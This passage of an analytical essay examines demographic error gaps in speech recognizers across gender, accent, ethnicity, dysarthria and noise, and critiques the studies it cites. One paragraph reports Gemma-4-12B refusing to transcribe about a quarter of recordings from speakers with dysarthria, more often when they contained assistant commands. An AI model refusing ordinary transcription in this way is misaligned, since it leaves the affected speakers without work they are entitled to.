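| Original training data | Women's WER | Men's WER | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, 14,000 hours | 9.8% → 6.8% | 14.2% → 9.6% | 4.4 → 2.8 points | 45% → 42% |
| Video, over 2 million hours | 7.1% → 6.0% | 9.8% → 8.5% | 2.7 → 2.5 points | 37% → 42% |

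Meta AI's *A new resource to help measure fairness in AI speech recognition systems* (2022) reports no significant reduction in the gaps. That is a fair description of the relative gaps, but the first model's absolute gap shrank by more than a third.

After fine-tuning, a man who dictated a 200-word message to that model would have about 19 words to correct instead of 28, and a woman would have about 14 instead of 20. The man is clearly better off, though he would still have more words to correct than the woman.

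A single wrong word can spoil a voice command. If errors occurred independently in each word, the share of ten-word commands with no mistakes would rise from 22% to 36% for men and from 36% to 49% for women. The gap between men and women would barely narrow, from 14 percentage points to 13. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are rough, but they show how the absolute gap in WER can shrink while the inequality users experience stays nearly the same.

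The relative gap matters more when people compete. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that commercial recognizers transcribe second-language speakers less accurately in automatically scored job interviews. An applicant gains little from a better transcript if the other applicants' transcripts improve in the same proportion.

### What skin type can and cannot show

Liu, Zhang and colleagues used skin type because the corpus, originally made for testing computer vision, already had labels for it. Skin colour does not change how a voice sounds, but they expected skin type to correlate with a factor that affects recognition. Meta AI suggests this factor is accent, but the corpus has no labels for accent or first language.

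Skin type is a crude substitute for accent and dialect. A speaker of African American English (AAE) from Detroit, an immigrant from Chennai and a Black Californian who speaks standard English could all be type VI, and many AAE speakers have lighter skin. Averages can also hide high error rates within a group. If a third of a group had a word error rate of 14% and the rest had 8%, the group's average would be only 10%. The small gap among types II to VI therefore does not show that the largest model worked equally well for AAE speakers. In the fine-tuning experiment, types III and IV had higher error rates than types V and VI.

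The researchers did not know how many people of each gender or skin type appeared in the training videos, so they could not rule out missing data as the cause of the gaps. They still suspected a deeper cause connected with speaking style, since the gaps remained after training on a very large video collection and fine-tuning on every skin type. The result for skin type I supports this, as it had the lowest error rate before and after fine-tuning but supplied only 10 of the 248 hours used. However, the experiment did not test targeted recording. Casual Conversations has more speech from women (312 hours) than from men (249 hours), and nobody tried adding extra speech from men, whose speech produced more errors.

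Later work also indicates that a group's error rate doesn't depend only on its share of the data. *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on second-language English lowered the overall WER from 10.2% to 7.2%. Speakers at level A2, the least proficient in the study, still had the highest error rate. Both they and the advanced C1 speakers were scarce in the data, but the C1 speakers, who supplied 16.5% of it, had the lowest error rate.

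Data may still matter here, because advanced learners sound more like the native speakers who dominate pretraining, so the recognizer had in effect already learned from a great deal of speech like theirs. The number of recordings that sound like a speaker may matter more than the number labeled with the speaker's group. This could also help explain a 2023 result for Irish, cited by Mojarad and Tang, in which error rates were unequal even though the training data were balanced across dialects.

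### Recognizers built on large language models

Many new recognizers pass the audio to a language model that has already learned from enormous amounts of written text. Most of that text is standard English, so such a model might be expected to widen the gaps. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine open models chosen in February 2026. One, a version of wav2vec 2.0, uses no language model. Three sizes of Whisper learn an implicit one from transcripts, and five newer recognizers contain a pretrained one. These are the results for six of the nine, using Fair-Speech for ethnicity and Common Voice for accent:

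| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | Gap | US accent | Indian accent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 points, 58% | 16.4% | 25.2% | 8.8 points, 54% |
| Whisper small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 points, 77% | 11.5% | 17.6% | 6.1 points, 53% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 points, 9% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 11.5 points, 155% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 points, 203% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 2.0 points, 35% |
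| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 points, 138% | 5.8% | 7.2% | 1.3 points, 23% |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 points, 60% | 10.6% | 12.9% | 2.2 points, 21% |

For Indian accents, the newer models have clearly reduced the gap by either measure. For Black speakers, the results are mixed. Qwen3-ASR has about a fifth of wav2vec's error rate on their speech, and the absolute gap with white speakers is much smaller, but it still makes three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Black speakers also had the highest error rate of the seven ethnic groups on all nine models. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports the same ranking for every model size it tested, no matter how much of the network the researchers removed to reduce the computation it needs.

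Ginjala and colleagues conclude that pretrained language models do not widen racial gaps, but that conclusion depends partly on their measure, which divides the highest group error rate by the lowest. Between Black and white speakers alone, three of the five newer models have a larger relative gap than any version of Whisper.

Whisper's small gap is suspicious. The researchers believe that making Whisper larger narrowed the gap, but the large model's WER for white speakers was 9.4%, compared with 3.3% for Asian speakers and 4.0% for white speakers in Meta's earlier test. A few white speakers whose recordings Whisper failed to transcribe could explain the difference. The newer study's confidence intervals would not show this because they were calculated as if the recordings were independent. The paper also describes Fair-Speech participants as reading identical sentences, but they chose their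 own words, so differences in wording may contribute to the gaps.

Differences between single models are also partly due to chance. Ginjala and colleagues found that retraining with another random seed can change an ethnicity gap. The models were trained on different data too, so the table can't isolate the effect of adding a language model.

The persistent gender gap in Casual Conversations does not appear in every dataset. On Common Voice, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had a WER of 8.0% for both men and women. On Fair-Speech, where gender is confounded with ethnicity, its WER was 6.8% for men and 3.1% for women.

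### Commercial systems and newer releases

Companies rarely publish error rates by group, so outsiders have to measure them. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), produced for the voice technology company Hume AI, compared commercial recognizers. The gap in error rates between native and non-native speakers of English ranged from 2.15 points for ElevenLabs' Scribe to 8.04 for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro, so a customer's choice of product can matter a great deal to non-native speakers.

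Gaps also exist in assistants that respond to speech directly. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken comprehension questions correctly when the voice had a General American accent and 88.1% when it had a Mandarin accent. A second closed system scored 94.6% and 89.8%. Both systems therefore gave nearly twice as many wrong answers with the Mandarin accent. The test measured comprehension instead of transcription, but the effect on the user is similar.

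Metzger and colleagues tested 16 systems and measured the gap between the standard accent and the one recognized worst. Averaged across the systems, this gap ranged from 9 points between Southern British and Irish English to 26 points between American and Vietnamese-accented English. The newest system they tested, Meta's Omnilingual ASR, had a gap of 9.2 points for Irish English, no better than the average since 2021.

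Newer systems sometimes make more errors than earlier ones, and the increase tends to be larger for minority accents. On L2-Arctic, a corpus of mostly non-native English, when a system did worse than an earlier one, its WER was higher by an average of 3.9 points for American speakers and 11.4 points for Vietnamese speakers. This is partly because accents with high error rates have more room for change in either direction. The most extreme case was MMS, which Meta built to cover more than a thousand languages. On one set of short sentences, its WER for English speakers whose first language is Nkore, spoken in Uganda, was 65 points higher than that of an earlier Whisper model.

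Developers can easily miss such failures. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English test sets in the technical reports for these systems, and only 12 accounted for accent diversity at all.

### Text that nobody spoke

A recognizer that generates text word by word can keep producing words when the audio gives little indication of what was said. Researchers call this invented text a hallucination. Ginjala and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found hallucinations in about 1% of Whisper's outputs and judged 38% of those cases harmful.

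In one test, Whisper large-v3 changed "grow sea monkeys" in Indian-accented speech to "go and see what happens". In another recording, it repeated "the 1st day of" over and over. Inserted words amounted to 9.6% of the words spoken in Indian-accented recordings, compared with 1.0% for US accents and 1.5% for Indian accents on the medium version of Whisper. All five recognizers with pretrained language models stayed below 3.1%.

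These insertions explain why the large model seems worse than the medium one on Indian accents, even though it substituted fewer wrong words (8.3% compared with 10.0%). The 511 Indian recordings contain only 5,154 words, and a single loop can add a hundred or more, so a few recordings could account for most of the increase. The confidence interval for the large model's WER is correspondingly wide, from 9.5% to 43.5%. The loops are a real danger to users, but the test is weak evidence that Indian accents in particular trigger them.

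An experiment with added silence supports this caution. When the researchers inserted silence equal to 75% of each recording's length, Whisper large-v3's WER rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers from England but fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian speakers. A stable weakness in recognizing one accent would be unlikely to reverse in this way.

Systems also invent text when transcribing other groups. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* reports that hallucinations remain a problem for most leading systems on African-accented English. In a study of speech from people with dysarthria, Moure and colleagues counted a transcript as hallucinated when its WER was above 100%. The share of hallucinated transcripts ranged from 2.6% for Mistral's Voxtral to 27.9% for Audio Flamingo 3, which tended to write an introduction before the transcript.

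Some models treated the speech as a request addressed to them. When given a clinical description of the speaker, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24% of recordings, and 52% of those containing commands for a digital assistant. Recording more speakers with dysarthria would not necessarily prevent this, because the model failed to carry out the transcription task as well as to recognize the words.

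### What a language model expects

A recognizer's learned word-order patterns can override unfamiliar grammar, and recent evidence suggests that their influence is strong. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2026 experiment in which Whisper large-v3 and two other recognizers did better than human listeners on coherent sentences, but only about as well as the listeners did when the surrounding words were scrambled.

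Making a recognizer more accurate overall does not necessarily reduce the extra errors it makes on dialect grammar. Mojarad and Tang compared two sizes of wav2vec 2.0 with the same training data. The larger had a lower word error rate (WER) on their recordings of African American English, 42.1% compared with 47.9%. But when a speaker omitted "is" or "are", its WER rose by 13.0 points, compared with 11.1 for the smaller one. Whisper's smallest English model had the lowest overall WER of the five systems tested, 28.5%, but these omissions raised it by 11.7 points, about 40% of its overall WER. Mojarad and Tang did not test whether these increases differed significantly between models.

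Fair-Speech is a poor test of this cause because people have few occasions to say "she happy" when asking for a song. A recognizer could do well on such commands and still rewrite AAE grammar in conversation.

Better data would probably help, because speech recognizers learn their preference for standard grammar from data. Coats's fine-tuned Whisper, for example, learned to transcribe "growed" without correcting it. But another hundred hours of African American English (AAE) speakers reading standard sentences might even make a recognizer more likely to insert "is" where speakers leave it out.

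### How a recognizer divides words

Whisper and many other recognizers write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Before training, a program builds the list of tokens by repeatedly joining the pair of symbols that occurs together most often in a collection of text. Common English words therefore become single tokens, while words from languages that are scarce in the text remain in pieces. A recognizer with a 98% chance of getting each token right will write a four-token word correctly only 92% of the time. *Beyond WER* (2025) warns that languages that need longer sequences of tokens may be harder for a model to learn.

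Lin and colleagues conclude that "more speech data cannot remedy" this bias because it lies in the vocabulary. They rely on *The Limits of Data Scaling* (2025), in which Liang, Ballier and colleagues ran Whisper large-v2 on up to two hours of speech in each of 49 languages. At every step they recorded the 50 tokens the model considered most likely, then counted how many different tokens appeared. The count correlated only weakly with the hours of training speech in the language, and the correlation was not statistically significant (r = 0.18). The writing system accounted for 63% of the variation. Languages written in the Latin alphabet used an average of 22,885 tokens, compared with 9,385 for Chinese and Japanese.

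The evidence from Liang and colleagues is too indirect to support such a strong conclusion. They measured which tokens Whisper considered, not how many errors tokenization caused. A language can use fewer tokens because Whisper's vocabulary contains fewer in its script. They also left out 16 languages in which Whisper had a character error rate of 30% or more, where a poor vocabulary might do the most harm. Among languages written in the Latin alphabet, those with more training speech used somewhat longer tokens.

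Results for Jamaican Patois suggest that new recordings can do a lot even when a language was rare in the original training. *TRIDENT* (2025) describes earlier work by Madden and colleagues, who collected 42.58 hours of it. The original Whisper large had a WER of 89%, and a fine-tuned Whisper medium had 30%. The researchers summarized their experiments in a formula, where M is the size of the model and D is the amount of training data:

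WER = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

*TRIDENT* presents this as evidence that more data helps more than a larger model, but the difference is tiny. Doubling the data lowers the WER by 17%, and doubling the model lowers it by 16%. If the formula holds that far beyond the original data, halving the WER through data alone would take about 13 times as much speech, which is achievable for a corpus of 42 hours.

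Tokenization is probably a minor cause of the remaining gaps for most accents of English, because the words "play some music" require the same tokens whatever the speaker's accent. It could matter more for local names and dialect words. A developer can address those by building the token list from more varied text, though the model then needs further training to use the new list.

### Cutting people off at a pause

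The simplest way for a voice assistant to decide that a person has finished speaking is to wait for a fixed period of silence. Suppose that period is one second, and someone who stutters says "call", then blocks for two seconds before saying "my sister". The recognizer never receives the last two words, so even a perfect recognizer could not transcribe them.

*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) reports a survey of people who stutter in which 36 of 59 (61%) said voice assistants cut them off, and 34 said assistants did not understand their speech well enough. One participant said that feeling rushed made their speech worse. Lin and colleagues point out that people with dementia may also pause mid-sentence to plan what to say, and that assistants mistake these pauses for the end of what they are saying.

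Training the recognizer on such speakers does not change the rule an assistant uses to detect the end of speech, but recordings of them can help developers set a better one. The same study adjusted that rule and significantly reduced how often the assistant cut speakers off in a collection of speech samples. Recordings used for this purpose must keep their long pauses, which the AfriVoices-KE reviewers treated as a reason for rejection.

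A longer pause limit makes the assistant slower for everyone, so a personal setting may be better than a single limit. Developers also need to test complete interactions, because most test corpora contain finished recordings, and a recognizer can have a low WER on them while the product still interrupts people.

### Noise and compressed audio

Noise can widen a gap that looks small in clean recordings. Ginjala and colleagues added background noise to Common Voice until the speech had ten times the power of the noise. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's word error rate rose from 5.8% to 7.4% for US accents and from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents. The absolute gap grew from 2.0 to 3.9 points and the relative gap from 35% to 53%. Noise probably does more damage when a pronunciation is unfamiliar because the recognizer already has fewer reliable cues.

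Much heavier damage to the recordings narrows relative gaps instead. When the researchers silenced 30% of each Fair-Speech recording, the ratio between the best and worst recognized ethnic groups shrank for all nine models, but only because recognition got much worse. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's overall WER, for example, rose from 4.7% to 33.9%.

More data could help here if it includes noisy speech from the affected groups. Developers can easily mix recorded noise into existing audio, but they still need recordings of those groups' accents. A corpus of only very clean recordings will not prepare a recognizer for speech on a Nairobi bus or in a crowded kitchen. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that removing noise before recognition can introduce distortions that harm underrepresented speech the most.

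The design of the recognizer may also limit what it can learn from better recordings. A recognizer compresses speech into a shorter sequence before passing it to a language model, and this compression can lose fine details of pronunciation. Ginjala and colleagues compared two recognizers of similar size. The highest accent error rate was 1.82 times the lowest for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, which compresses speech little, and 3.30 times the lowest for Granite-Speech 2B, which compresses it heavily. They conclude that compression affects accent gaps more than the size of the language model does.

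That conclusion depends heavily on Granite-Speech 2B's very low WER of 3.1% for Canadians, who supplied only 99 recordings. Between US and Indian accents, which have far more recordings, Granite had a relative gap of 24%, smaller than Qwen3-ASR's 35%. Testing whether compression keeps a recognizer from benefiting from more varied speech would require training the same model at several levels of compression, with and without the added accents.
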